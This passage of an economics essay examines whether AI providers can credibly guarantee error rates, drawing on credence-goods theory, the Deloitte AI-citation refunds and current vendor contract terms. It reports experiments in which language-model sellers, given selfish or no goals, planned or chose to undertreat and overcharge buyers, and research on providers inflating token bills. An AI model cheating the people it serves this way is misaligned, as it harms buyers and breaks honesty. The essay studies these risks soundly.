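# Can reliability be guaranteed by contract for general-purpose AI models when errors are hard to verify?

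## Why buyers often cannot tell whether a model's answer is right

An error-rate guarantee is a contractual promise that no more than a stated share of outputs on stated tasks will be wrong. A buyer of light bulbs can enforce a similar promise by counting the bulbs that don't light. Enforcement is harder for a buyer of answers from a general-purpose AI model (also called a foundation model, which customers use for purposes they choose), because a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one. Often the buyer cannot tell them apart even after using them. If nobody can detect a breach, the promise protects the buyer very little, and an honest seller gains little by keeping it.

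### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the Australian arm of Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Emails the department later released show that on 1 July 2025, three days before the date of the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults in the footnotes and references. Nine concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers. Nobody at the department seems to have noticed that some of the cited works did not exist, and a check for broken links cannot catch an invented book that has no link.

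Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors in Deloitte's report. He came across a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, whose title was well outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He checked with colleagues whether the works under their names were real, then emailed journalists at the Australian Financial Review (Graell, 2025, *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*). Rudge found about 20 errors, according to Above the Law's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report*.

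The department found out about the errors on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report, when the newspaper asked it for comment. That afternoon Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that a few titles did not match their sources and that the content of the cited articles was accurate. It asked the department to approve the wording. An official declined because the statement rested on Deloitte's own assurances. The department had no independent view of whether Deloitte's account of the errors was right. Five days later the newspaper raised a more serious error. Deloitte had quoted a Federal Court judge, whose name it misspelt, from paragraphs that the court's order does not contain.

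In a letter that the Department of Finance has since released, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI tools at the end of the job to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte was itself a customer for model output, and although it had trained staff and a policy on checking, it passed the errors on to a client who also missed them. Deloitte told the finance officials that it had informed its client of the cause. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote back for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors.

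Rishniw also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price, and CFO Dive later confirmed that Deloitte had repaid it. Rishniw described that payment as conditional on a report of professional quality. The amount repaid did not depend on how many references were false or what harm they did. Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood.

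In October 2026 the government of Western Australia sought a refund of the A$166,000 it had paid Deloitte for a study of university mergers. A post on Reddit had started the complaints about made-up references, and Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but that Deloitte had totalled at A$399 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Deloitte had disclosed in the study that it used generative AI, but evidently no one on the buyer's side checked closely enough. In a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government, Deloitte cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). A local news outlet investigated, and internal emails show that Deloitte helped to write the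 government's response (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

These are only the cases that outsiders happened to catch, so they don't show how often AI-assisted work contains errors. Outsiders could catch them because the governments had published the documents. A company that asks a model to summarise a contract or estimate the size of a market keeps the answer to itself, so no outside expert will come across it.

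### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods such as repairs and medical treatment, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after use.

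The label "credence good" covers two kinds of ignorance, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace to separate strands of research. In the first, the buyer does not know what she needed. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces sound brake shoes. The driver's brakes work afterwards, as they would if the old shoes had been faulty, so she cannot tell whether she needed the repair. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. Someone who pays extra for organic vegetables, for example, cannot taste how they were grown.

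A buyer may not know what a model's answer should contain, or may know but be unable to tell whether the answer contains it. A shop owner who asks a model to draft a lease may get a document with no clause on subletting and not know whether she needs one. A manager who asks for a summary of 300 customer complaints knows what he wants, but he cannot tell whether the summary reflects all of them without reading the complaints. The Australian department was in the manager's position on the footnotes, since it plainly wanted references to real works. It was in the shop owner's position on its main question, whether the welfare system was operating as intended, which is why it had hired someone. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes users of AI systems as often unable to verify a system's quality before or after use.

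The credence-goods literature is largely about fraud. It assumes an expert seller, such as a mechanic, who knows what the customer needs and may lie about it. The developer of a model, by contrast, generally does not know which of the model's answers to a given customer are wrong, but may know from testing roughly how often it errs on certain kinds of question. This is one reason to focus more on guarantees for an error rate, which the developer might be able to offer, than on guarantees for each answer.

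### Observable and verifiable errors

Suppose the buyer does notice an error. It may still be no use in a dispute. A fact is observable if the parties to the contract can see it for themselves. It is verifiable if one of them can prove it to a court or an arbitrator at reasonable cost. Darby (1975), in *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition*, made the gap between the two the centre of his analysis: after a sale, buyer and seller may both know things about the product that they could demonstrate to a disinterested outsider only at prohibitive cost. A contract that relies on such facts is to that extent unenforceable. (Formal models of credence goods use "verifiability" more narrowly, for the buyer's ability to establish which service the seller performed.)

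One footnote in the Australian report drew two complaints, one easy to prove and the other hard. Deloitte cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under a title that Carney never used. Anyone can prove that by opening the journal, and Deloitte conceded it the same day. The other complaint concerned what the article argued. Deloitte had used it to support a recommendation for a modular computer system, but the newspaper's enquiry suggested that Carney was arguing against the kind of system at issue. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and, in its letter to the department, misguided. Even if both sides had read the article and privately agreed that the citation misrepresented it, the department would have needed specialists in welfare law to testify about what Carney meant, and Deloitte could have hired its own. In that situation, the seller can easily deny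 the error, and a rational buyer would not pursue it over a single footnote.

### What it costs to check an answer

How easily a buyer can check a model's answer depends on the type of output. Errors in computer code are about the easiest to prove when the code fails a test, because the test takes seconds and both parties can rerun it in front of an arbitrator. Passing a test is weaker evidence, since the code may still fail on inputs the test did not cover.

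A citation takes longer to check, though anyone with access to a library catalogue can look one up. Showing that a work does not exist is harder than showing that it does, and the newspaper's enquiry relied on Crawford's own confirmation that she had not written the books. Checking a whole report is also laborious. The draft that the department checked for broken links had at least 138 footnotes, and after the scandal broke someone went through the references line by line, marking each one as accurate or in need of review. Some are marked "Unable to find", and others have notes on smaller slips, such as a Senate report credited to the wrong committee. It is not obvious how to count the errors, either. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* lists ten references to one non-existent book, which could be ten errors or one. People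 who never bought anything from the seller often have to do the checking. A hospital librarian told Retraction Watch (2026) that fake references in journals make her job "so much harder".

Checking a model's legal or medical answer requires an expert, whose fee may well exceed what the buyer paid for the answer. Waiting to see how things turn out is a poor substitute. Emons notes that a wisdom tooth can ache even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the ache does not prove that the dentist neglected it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a field experiment in which researchers sent one patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The researchers could call those recommendations wrong only because they had settled the right answer beforehand, whereas an ordinary patient visits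 one dentist without knowing the right answer.

Forecasts are the hardest answers to check. A buyer cannot check a projection of demand in 2035 until 2035, by which time the contract may have lapsed and the developer may have withdrawn the model. If the forecast was a probability, one outcome is still weak evidence of whether it was right, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

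Buyers get all of these from the same model, often in a single reply and under the same price list. The Western Australian study shows how thoroughly they can be mixed in one document, whoever or whatever wrote each part. A reader can look up its references and redo its sums, but only years of experience with a merged university could show whether a merger would bring the projected benefits. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) notes that analyses of past mergers cast doubt on those benefits.

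The errors that buyers find are mostly the ones that are easy to check. The complaints against Deloitte concern references, quotations and arithmetic, and they don't establish whether the parts of the reports that are harder to check were sound. The Australian department checked the references line by line, but that check did not cover the review of computer code it had also paid for. A guarantee that counts only the errors a buyer reports will have the same bias, so a model could easily meet it while doing badly on the questions where the buyer most needs help.

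### Why a general-purpose model has no single error rate

Even a buyer who could check everything for free would face a further difficulty, which is that "the error rate of the model" does not refer to anything until someone specifies the questions. An error rate is an average over a task distribution, the mix of inputs that the model has to deal with. If a share *w*₁ of a buyer's tasks are of one type, on which the model errs at rate *e*₁, a share *w*₂ are of another type with error rate *e*₂, and so on, then the buyer's overall error rate is

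*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

A model might get 2% of short coding tasks wrong and 20% of legal questions (the numbers are invented). A software firm whose work is nine-tenths code and one-tenth law would then see an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, while a law office using the same model with the opposite mix would see 18.2%. A promise of "no more than 5% errors" would be true for the software firm but far from true for the law office. Estimating the error rate for each type of task is a separate statistical problem.

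The seller of a specialised product more or less fixes the mix of tasks by deciding what the product is for. With a general-purpose model, the buyer chooses the mix and can change it after signing. Darby saw the same problem in proposals for unlimited car warranties. How often a car needs repair depends partly on how its owner drives, and an owner with an unlimited warranty has less reason to drive carefully. Similarly, a customer with a flat guarantee on a model's answers would have less reason to phrase questions carefully or to keep the hardest ones away from the model. The seller has to include that risk in the price or guarantee only some of the model's uses.

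A published accuracy figure can still help. Erlei and colleagues ran a simulated market in which people could delegate decisions, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, the latter representing how well its performance would generalise. Participants who saw only the accuracy score avoided bad systems far better than those who saw neither score. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. However, the experimenters chose the tasks, whereas a company using a model for its own tasks has to guess how well a score from other tasks predicts the model's performance.

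### Some contract terms

An express warranty is a specific promise about a product that becomes part of the contract. In a disclaimer, the seller states that it makes no promise about quality. A service-level agreement is a contract schedule that sets measured service targets and the remedy for missing them. A liability cap limits the total one party can owe the other. An error-rate guarantee would be a numerical express warranty, probably in a service-level agreement, and its value to the buyer would depend heavily on how much the disclaimer and the cap limited it. Limits on liability can also come from outside the contract. For example, Deloitte's letters to the Australian department include a notice that a scheme approved under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability.

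## What the economics of credence goods says about guarantees

Economists developed the theory of credence goods mostly with mechanics and doctors in mind, but its main finding applies fairly well to AI models. A market for such goods can work if somebody can prove afterwards either what the seller did or whether it solved the buyer's problem. An error-rate guarantee depends on the second kind of proof.

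### Three ways to cheat a customer

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, combined scattered theories in one model. A customer has either a minor problem or a serious one and does not know which. The seller can provide a cheap treatment, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes both. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the customer decides whether to buy. If she does, the seller diagnoses the problem, picks a treatment and charges one of the two prices. The customer then learns whether the problem has gone away. She may not learn which treatment she received, or whether a cheaper one would have worked.

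A dishonest seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to a customer with a serious problem, who pays and still has the problem. Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment to a customer with a minor problem, which works but wastes money. Overcharging means performing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. A seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, because billing for a new engine without installing it is more profitable than installing it. Sellers are tempted to overtreat only when customers can check what was done, for example by asking the mechanic for the old parts.

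All three have counterparts in AI services. A provider undertreats a customer if it answers a hard legal question with a small, cheap model, or stops a larger model before it has done enough computation to get the answer right. It overtreats her if it runs a long chain of reasoning on a question that a quick reply would have answered, and charges for all of it. It overcharges her if it bills for a large model while serving a small one, or bills for output the model never produced.

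The way a provider bills affects which kind of abuse is profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the fixed part of a taxi fare gives the driver a reason to serve many passengers instead of taking one the long way round. A flat monthly subscription to a chatbot similarly removes the reward for needless computation, but it increases the incentive for undertreatment, since the provider keeps whatever it saves by using less computation.

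The analogy is weaker on diagnosis because an AI provider, unlike the mechanic, generally does not know which answers are wrong. Some failures that look like undertreatment are therefore honest errors. A provider that gave a guarantee would have to pay for those too and charge for the risk.

### Billing for tokens that the buyer cannot count

Researchers have worked out overcharging in more detail than any other abuse for AI. Providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model produces in one step. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, start from the fact that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word either way and cannot prove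 the count is false.

One possible safeguard is to make the provider disclose the probability the model gave each token. Models usually choose each token from a shortlist of likely candidates, so a reported token that was not on the shortlist would expose the provider. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest set of tokens that passes this test is NP-hard, so a provider is unlikely to have an efficient way to cheat as much as possible.

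However, a provider can overcharge profitably without reaching the maximum overcharge. The researchers wrote a simple procedure that splits some of the tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it is not. They ran it on a small open model's answers to 600 prompts. It inflated the bill by up to 11.2% when the shortlist covered 99% of the probability, by 1.8% at 95%, and by 0.28% at 90%. They set the model to vary its wording a good deal, as people do for creative writing, which makes unusual tokens more plausible. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of the check over a wide range of profit margins.

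Their remedy is to charge by the character. They proved that a price summed over tokens removes the provider's incentive to misreport them only if it depends solely on the characters in the text. A provider could keep its average profit margin by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. It would lose money on some answers, especially in languages other than English, but 92% to 94% of answers stayed profitable in their tests on the same small model.

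Charging by the character does not stop a provider from making its model wordier. The mechanic example would suggest this, because once the customer can check the bill, needless work becomes the more attractive way to raise it. The buyer also cannot tell from an accurate character count whether the answer is right.

Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that this kind of fraud is possible and could be profitable, but they did not show that any provider commits it. A provider that committed it would breach its own terms and risk its reputation. The researchers reply that firms often breach contracts when the incentive is strong enough, and that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

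### Proving the input or proving the result

Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that sellers will choose honest prices and treatments if three conditions hold. The customers must be alike. Once diagnosed, a customer must in effect be committed to getting the treatment from the same seller. Finally, either the customer must be able to verify which treatment she received, or a liability rule must protect her from being given a cheap treatment that doesn't work. Liability requires proof of the result. Every earlier paper they reviewed assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that the treatment was verifiable or that the seller was liable for the result.

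An AI service can lack both. On the input side, the buyer does not see which model ran or how much computation it used, and the provider keeps the records. Technical tests exist for checking whether the provider served the promised model, but they are harder to use than inspecting an old brake shoe. On the result side, the driver in the theory at least knows whether her car starts, but a manager with an AI summary of customer complaints may not know whether it is accurate, and may never find out.

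Some AI services are less opaque. A buyer who runs an openly available model on her own hardware knows the input because she chose it, although Artola Velasco and colleagues note that most users cannot host such models. A buyer of code can at least verify that it passes an agreed test. Buyers who send questions about law, medicine or strategy to somebody else's model are the least able to check what they get, and a guarantee would be worth most to them.

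In these terms, a promise to serve a named model with a stated amount of computation is a promise about the input. An error-rate guarantee is a liability rule that the parties write themselves. In theory, both kinds of promise can work equally well.

### A worked example

Dulleck and colleagues tested that theory in a laboratory market. A treatment that worked was worth 10 to the buyer, and one that failed was worth nothing. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and the expensive one cost 6. Half of the buyers had the serious problem. Prices were whole numbers, and a buyer and seller who did not trade got 1.6 each.

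Suppose first that there are no rules. A selfish seller always performs the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two prices. The treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. Each side gets 1.6 if they don't trade, so the buyer can pay at most 3 and still be better off trading. At that price the seller makes only 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than 1.6. No price makes trading worthwhile for both sides, so the market collapses.

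If the seller is liable, every treatment must work. The buyer is then sure of getting 10 and will pay up to 8. The seller still charges the higher price every time, but has to use the expensive treatment on half of the buyers, so the average cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. The seller makes 4 and the buyer gains 2. The overcharging affects only how the two share the gains.

If instead the buyer can verify the input, the seller must charge the price of the treatment performed. The seller can then post prices of 6 and 10. Either treatment earns a profit of 4, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. A buyer who understands this expects to pay 8 on average for something worth 10. The seller again gains 4 and the buyer 2, so in theory it makes no difference which rule applies.

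### What happened in the laboratory

The experiment, published in 2011, had 936 participants, all students. The researchers switched four features of the market on or off, which gave 16 versions: liability, verifiability of the input, the buyer's ability to recognise a seller from earlier rounds, and competition between sellers. Participants traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds and earned real money. Efficiency means the share of the possible gains from trade that they achieved. The results without competition or recognisable sellers were as follows.

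| Rule | Buyers who traded | Serious problems undertreated | Efficiency | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Input verifiable | 50% | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Seller liable | 82% | impossible | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | impossible | 81% | 2.37 |

Liability worked roughly as the theory predicted. Verifying the input had almost no effect, and buyers without liability would have earned more by not trading. The market with no rule did better than predicted because some sellers were honest without being forced to be. About a quarter of sellers provided the right treatment in every round.

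Verifying the input failed because sellers posted prices with equal profit on both treatments, as the theory requires, only about 4% of the time. They most often posted 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because each side would make 3 on average with an honest seller, but they give the seller a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, and so a reason to undertreat. Equal profits did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller makes 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem makes 6 from the cheap one and 2 from the expensive one. Some sellers chose the expensive one for these buyers, apparently because they disliked seeing the buyer earn more than they did.

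Competition made verification somewhat more useful. When sellers competed, efficiency was 13% with no rule and 34% with a verifiable input, rising to 46% when buyers could also recognise sellers. With competition and liability, efficiency was between 88% and 96%, but sellers cut their prices so far that they made less than the 1.6 they would have got from not trading. Some AI providers that compete on guarantees may likewise charge less for them than they cost to honour.

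The experiment suggests that, for an AI buyer, a contract that names the model is a poor substitute for one that covers errors. The participants were students setting prices in a game, so I would not draw a stronger conclusion about how professional vendors set prices.

A bigger reason for caution is that the experiment imposed liability through its rules. A seller whose customer had a serious problem could not select the cheap treatment, so no buyer had to notice a failure, collect evidence or go to court, and no seller could dispute a claim. Buyers could also work out from their own earnings whether the treatment had sufficed, since it was worth either 10 or nothing. The 84% efficiency was achieved under perfect enforcement, so it is not evidence of how well a promise works when the buyer has to enforce it.

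Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets. A court cannot easily measure whether a patient is still in pain, and the outcome may depend on what the patient did after treatment. Both difficulties apply to AI, where an error may be hard to prove and may result from the customer's vague question. They add that a seller who is liable but cannot diagnose perfectly has a reason to overtreat. An AI provider in that position might run its most expensive model on every question, or hedge its answers until they were of little use.

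### Language models as sellers

Two later studies put language models into the same market. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. In the first part, four copies of the model acted as sellers and four as buyers in a single round of trading, with 40 simulated markets for each combination of rule and instructions. All buyers traded when sellers were liable, and none did otherwise, even when the input was verifiable. Sellers given no goal, or told to maximise their own earnings, generally planned to cheat.

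Erlei then recruited human buyers online and had some trade with human sellers and others with Claude, which acted for a human who would keep the earnings. With no rule, 66% of buyers were willing to trade with a human and between 44% and 50% with the model, depending on what trading data it had seen. Their wariness was justified, because the model in this part always undertreated them when it could. The market achieved 61% of its potential total income with human sellers and 37% or 38% with the model. (This measure differs from the one in the 2011 experiment, so the percentages are not comparable.) Under liability, 77% or 78% of buyers traded whether the seller was a human or the model, and both kinds of market achieved about 84% of potential income.

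In another part of the study, human sellers could delegate to the model and choose its goal. With no rule in place, 80% of buyers traded when they could see the goal, compared with 66% when they could not. Efficiency was also higher when the goal was visible, at 74% compared with 52%, because buyers favoured models instructed to maximise the joint earnings of buyer and seller. This result does not show that disclosure could replace a guarantee, because the experimenter made sure that what buyers saw was true. A real provider's customer would have to trust the provider's description of the model's instructions. Those instructions also would not make the model accurate, and in this game every diagnosis was perfect.

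Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They ran 600 single-round markets, 50 for each combination of three rules and four sets of instructions. Under liability, every buyer traded. With no rule, buyers traded only when sellers were instructed to maximise joint earnings, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money. Sellers with no stated goal always planned to undertreat and overcharge.

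They also ran markets of 16 rounds, 15 for each combination, leaving out liability because liability had already solved the problem. Most buyers now traded, but only because prices fell. Sellers with selfish instructions or no instructions kept cheating, and buyers did not punish them. Buyers seemed to consider how high the prices were but not what the gap between them implied about the seller's incentives. When sellers had no stated goal and buyers could not recognise them, making the input verifiable lowered efficiency from 47% to 9%. In the corresponding competitive markets of 2011, which had human traders, verifiability had raised efficiency.

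These results apply more directly to AI agents that trade on somebody's behalf than to a company that buys answers from a developer, where the seller is a firm with lawyers and future customers and the model is its product. Still, liability worked with students, people recruited online and two language models, while verifying the input gave mixed results. All of these experiments enforced liability automatically, so repeating them does not show that it would be enforced in practice.

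### A truthful certificate that few buyers understand

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which certifying a reliable provider's quality can fail even though the certificate is true. Two providers compete for users, and each chooses between a fast, cheap AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to develop and run. A provider with the reliable model can buy certification, such as an audit or a standardised test report, but only some users understand it.

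Let *v* be the value of the extra reliability to a user, ℓ the cost to her of the slower answers, and λ the share of users who understand the certificate. Everyone notices the delay, but only the users who understand the certificate take account of the reliability when they choose. On average, then, users perceive the advantage of the better model as

λ*v* − ℓ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reliability is worth 10 to users and the delay takes away 2. If every user understood the certificate, the better model would have an advantage of 8. If only one in ten understands it, the perceived advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the better model looks worse than its rival even at the same price. The provider can raise λ, the share of users who understand the certificate, by spending more on certification, but each further increase costs more than the last, and at some point the gain no longer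 covers the expense.

The result can be what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. For a range of development costs, both providers sell the unreliable model, although users and providers together would be better off if one provider offered the reliable one. Every user of the reliable model would benefit from it, but its provider can only charge for the benefit that users recognise.

Liability works differently in their model because users don't have to understand anything. Suppose the reliable AI model costs *c* more per query to run and prevents harm *d* per query. If a provider expects to pay a fraction *m* of any harm it causes, the effective extra cost of the reliable model falls to *c* − *md*. That narrows the range in which both providers choose the unreliable model.

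This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured λ for buyers of AI services. The conclusion about liability follows quite directly from the assumption that providers pay for harm. If nobody detects the errors, *m* is close to zero and liability changes little. Zhang and colleagues accept that some harms are hard to trace to a provider, and warn that heavy liability could make models refuse too many requests. A large company can hire people to read an audit report, so the trap seems more likely to affect small firms and private users.

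Some evidence suggests that buyers have trouble acting on good information, but it doesn't show that certificates are useless. In the simulated AI market run by Erlei and colleagues, participants who saw both quality scores for every system avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Participants who saw only an accuracy score used it well. This is mildly encouraging for error-rate guarantees, because a promised rate and a sum payable for exceeding it are easier to compare than two audit reports. The buyer would still need a way to find out when the seller had exceeded the rate.

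### Reputation as a substitute for a contract

A seller may have good reason to be reliable even without an enforceable promise. A developer that serves customers badly can lose their future business, which may be worth far more than it saves by lowering quality. Reputation requires neither a court nor an agreed definition of an error, and it can cover qualities that are hard to put into a contract, such as whether a summary has the right emphasis. A large developer's many customers can also share their experiences. Erlei cites a field experiment on repair services by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers.

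Reputation depends on customers knowing when a seller has served them badly. In the 2011 experiment, when there was no other rule, letting buyers recognise sellers made buyers more trusting and raised trade from 45% to 63%. It also reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated serious problems about as often as before (56% against 53%).

The buyers did react to bad experiences. In the markets without liability or recognisable sellers, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful treatment, but only 32% did after a failed one. But a buyer with a minor problem is satisfied with the cheap treatment, and so learns nothing about what the seller would have done with a serious one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, where reputation had a large effect. One likely explanation is that buyers in those experiments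 always discovered cheating.

The 2011 experiment may understate what reputation can do for an AI developer. Everyone knew that round 16 was the last, so a selfish seller could cheat in that round without losing future business. Buyers who expect cheating in the last round have no reason to reward honesty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI developer has no known end date. The buyers in the experiment also saw only their own history with a seller, while buyers of AI models can read about other people's experiences.

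Repeated trading did not reliably help in the GPT-5.1 markets either. When sellers had selfish instructions, making them recognisable cut the buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from $160 to $55 in the game's currency, below the about $102 that buyers would have earned by never trading. When the sellers had no stated goal, the same change raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub found no consistent effect of reputation on total earnings.

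Users of AI models often get poorer feedback than players in these games, who saw a payoff after each round. Participants in the study by Erlei and colleagues completed ten rounds of each task and learned only a little about how much to rely on the AI systems. Zhang and colleagues argue that reputation forms slowly when answers sound persuasive whether or not they are right. When feedback takes years, as with a long-range forecast, the developer may have replaced the model by then, so buyers learn little about the one now on sale.

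When mistakes are easy to see, as when code crashes, reputation can discipline a developer quite well, and customers have less need of a guarantee. Otherwise, customers will judge a model by what they can see, such as its speed and prose, and a developer that cares about its reputation will improve those first. Reputation can discipline a developer without a court, but only if someone finds the errors. A contract has an advantage here because it can fund checks on a sample of the answers that the customer would never have checked.

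## What software and AI contracts promise today

In their standard business contracts, Anthropic and OpenAI expressly refuse to promise that a model's answers will be accurate. This follows a pattern that software vendors set decades ago. Both companies do promise to pay for certain copyright claims, and cloud companies that sell access to models promise that the service will be running.

### How software came to be sold "as is"

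A company that commissions a custom program usually agrees with the developer on a written specification and an acceptance test. The company runs the program on agreed test cases and withholds part of the price until the program passes. Both sides can watch the same test, so a failure is easy to prove.

Packaged software became a mass market in the 1980s, and a vendor with a hundred thousand customers could not negotiate a specification with each of them. Under a typical licence, the vendor promised that the disk would be readable and sold the program itself "as is", meaning the buyer accepted any faults. Business customers were often also promised that the program would do substantially what its documentation described. If it did not, the vendor had to repair it or refund the price, and owed nothing further. When vendors began to run programs on their own servers and charge for access, they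 added credits for downtime.

The "as is" clause is still common. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, counts similar disclaimers on 292 of 352 platforms, including Netflix (*No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*, 2026).

Vendors defend these clauses on two main grounds. They don't know what customers will do with the product, since one may use a spreadsheet program to keep a guest list and another to value a bond portfolio. The loss from a fault can also be far larger than the price. If the vendor of a $200 program had to cover a $2 million trading loss, it would have to charge customers who only keep guest lists for a risk they don't create.

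Critics reply that disclaimers make the people least able to prevent defects pay for them. The buyer of a closed program cannot read or correct its code, while the vendor can fix a defect once for everyone. A vendor that pays nothing for defects also has less reason to look for them before release.

Both arguments have some force, because the vendor is better placed to prevent the fault and the customer to decide how much to risk on the program. Similarly, an AI developer can lower a model's error rate, but only the buyer knows whether an answer will be used in a birthday speech or a merger agreement. That is a reason to split the losses between them, which standard contracts mostly don't do.

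The older promises also mean much less when a vendor applies them to a model. The manual for an accounting program describes a function that adds up a column, and anyone can reproduce a wrong total. The documentation for a model mostly explains how to send a request and what form the reply will take, so a false reply in the right form conforms to it. The buyer also learns less from an acceptance test, because the model may answer the same question differently next time and the developer may update it. A refund for one wrong answer might come to a few cents.

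### Anthropic's terms

As of November 2026, clause D.3 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate. The customer must also acknowledge, and tell its own users, that they should not rely on factual assertions in outputs without checking them independently.

Under clause L.2, Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. In L.1, it warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing won't break its own corporate rules.

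Clause L.3 limits what either side can recover. It excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and lost business, and caps recovery for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limits apply even to negligence. If a firm spent $30,000 on the service in the past year and lost $500,000 because the model misread a lease, it could recover at most $30,000, and only if it had a legal ground for a claim, which L.2 makes hard to find.

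Anthropic does, however, agree in clause K.1 to defend the customer and pay the judgment if a third party sues over intellectual property, whether the claim concerns the model's training data or its output. The liability cap does not apply to this promise, which lawyers call an indemnity. K.3 excludes some claims, including those that arise from the customer's own inputs, its changes to the output, or uses it should have known were infringing. Anthropic may therefore owe the customer an unlimited sum if a model copies a paragraph from a textbook and the publisher sues, but the customer bears the loss if the paragraph is original and false.

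### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's current standard agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and still carried that date when ConductAtlas checked it in August. On 30 April 2026, the US General Services Administration approved a version for federal buyers, with changes to matters such as disputes and renewals. In that version, OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". In the next clause, it declines to guarantee that customer content, which includes the model's outputs, will be accurate. The customer is solely responsible for evaluating accuracy, and liability is again capped at 12 months' payments. OpenAI used the same wording in May 2025, and its earlier *Business Terms* combined a similar warranty with a similar disclaimer.

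A buyer could argue that OpenAI's warranty requires the service to match its published test scores. OpenAI defines documentation as any documentation it gives the customer or makes public, which might include the scores, and the disclaimer does not override the warranty. It is uncertain whether a court would agree. Even if one did, the warranty would help the buyer little, because a score describes performance on the test's questions rather than the buyer's.

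OpenAI also reserves the right to update its services. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A customer who can't easily measure accuracy may not notice a decline in that time, and it is unclear whether more wrong answers would count as reduced functionality.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, extend the copyright indemnity to outputs and add rules for particular products. Under these rules, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its output and should not rely primarily on it when making decisions about a patient. Output from the financial products "may be inaccurate, delayed, or outdated". These rules weaken one of the vendors' traditional defences, that they don't know how customers will use their products. OpenAI knows roughly what a hospital or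 a bank will do with a product built for it, yet it makes no promise about accuracy there either. The size of the possible losses or the difficulty of measuring errors seems to explain its caution better.

### What an uptime agreement measures

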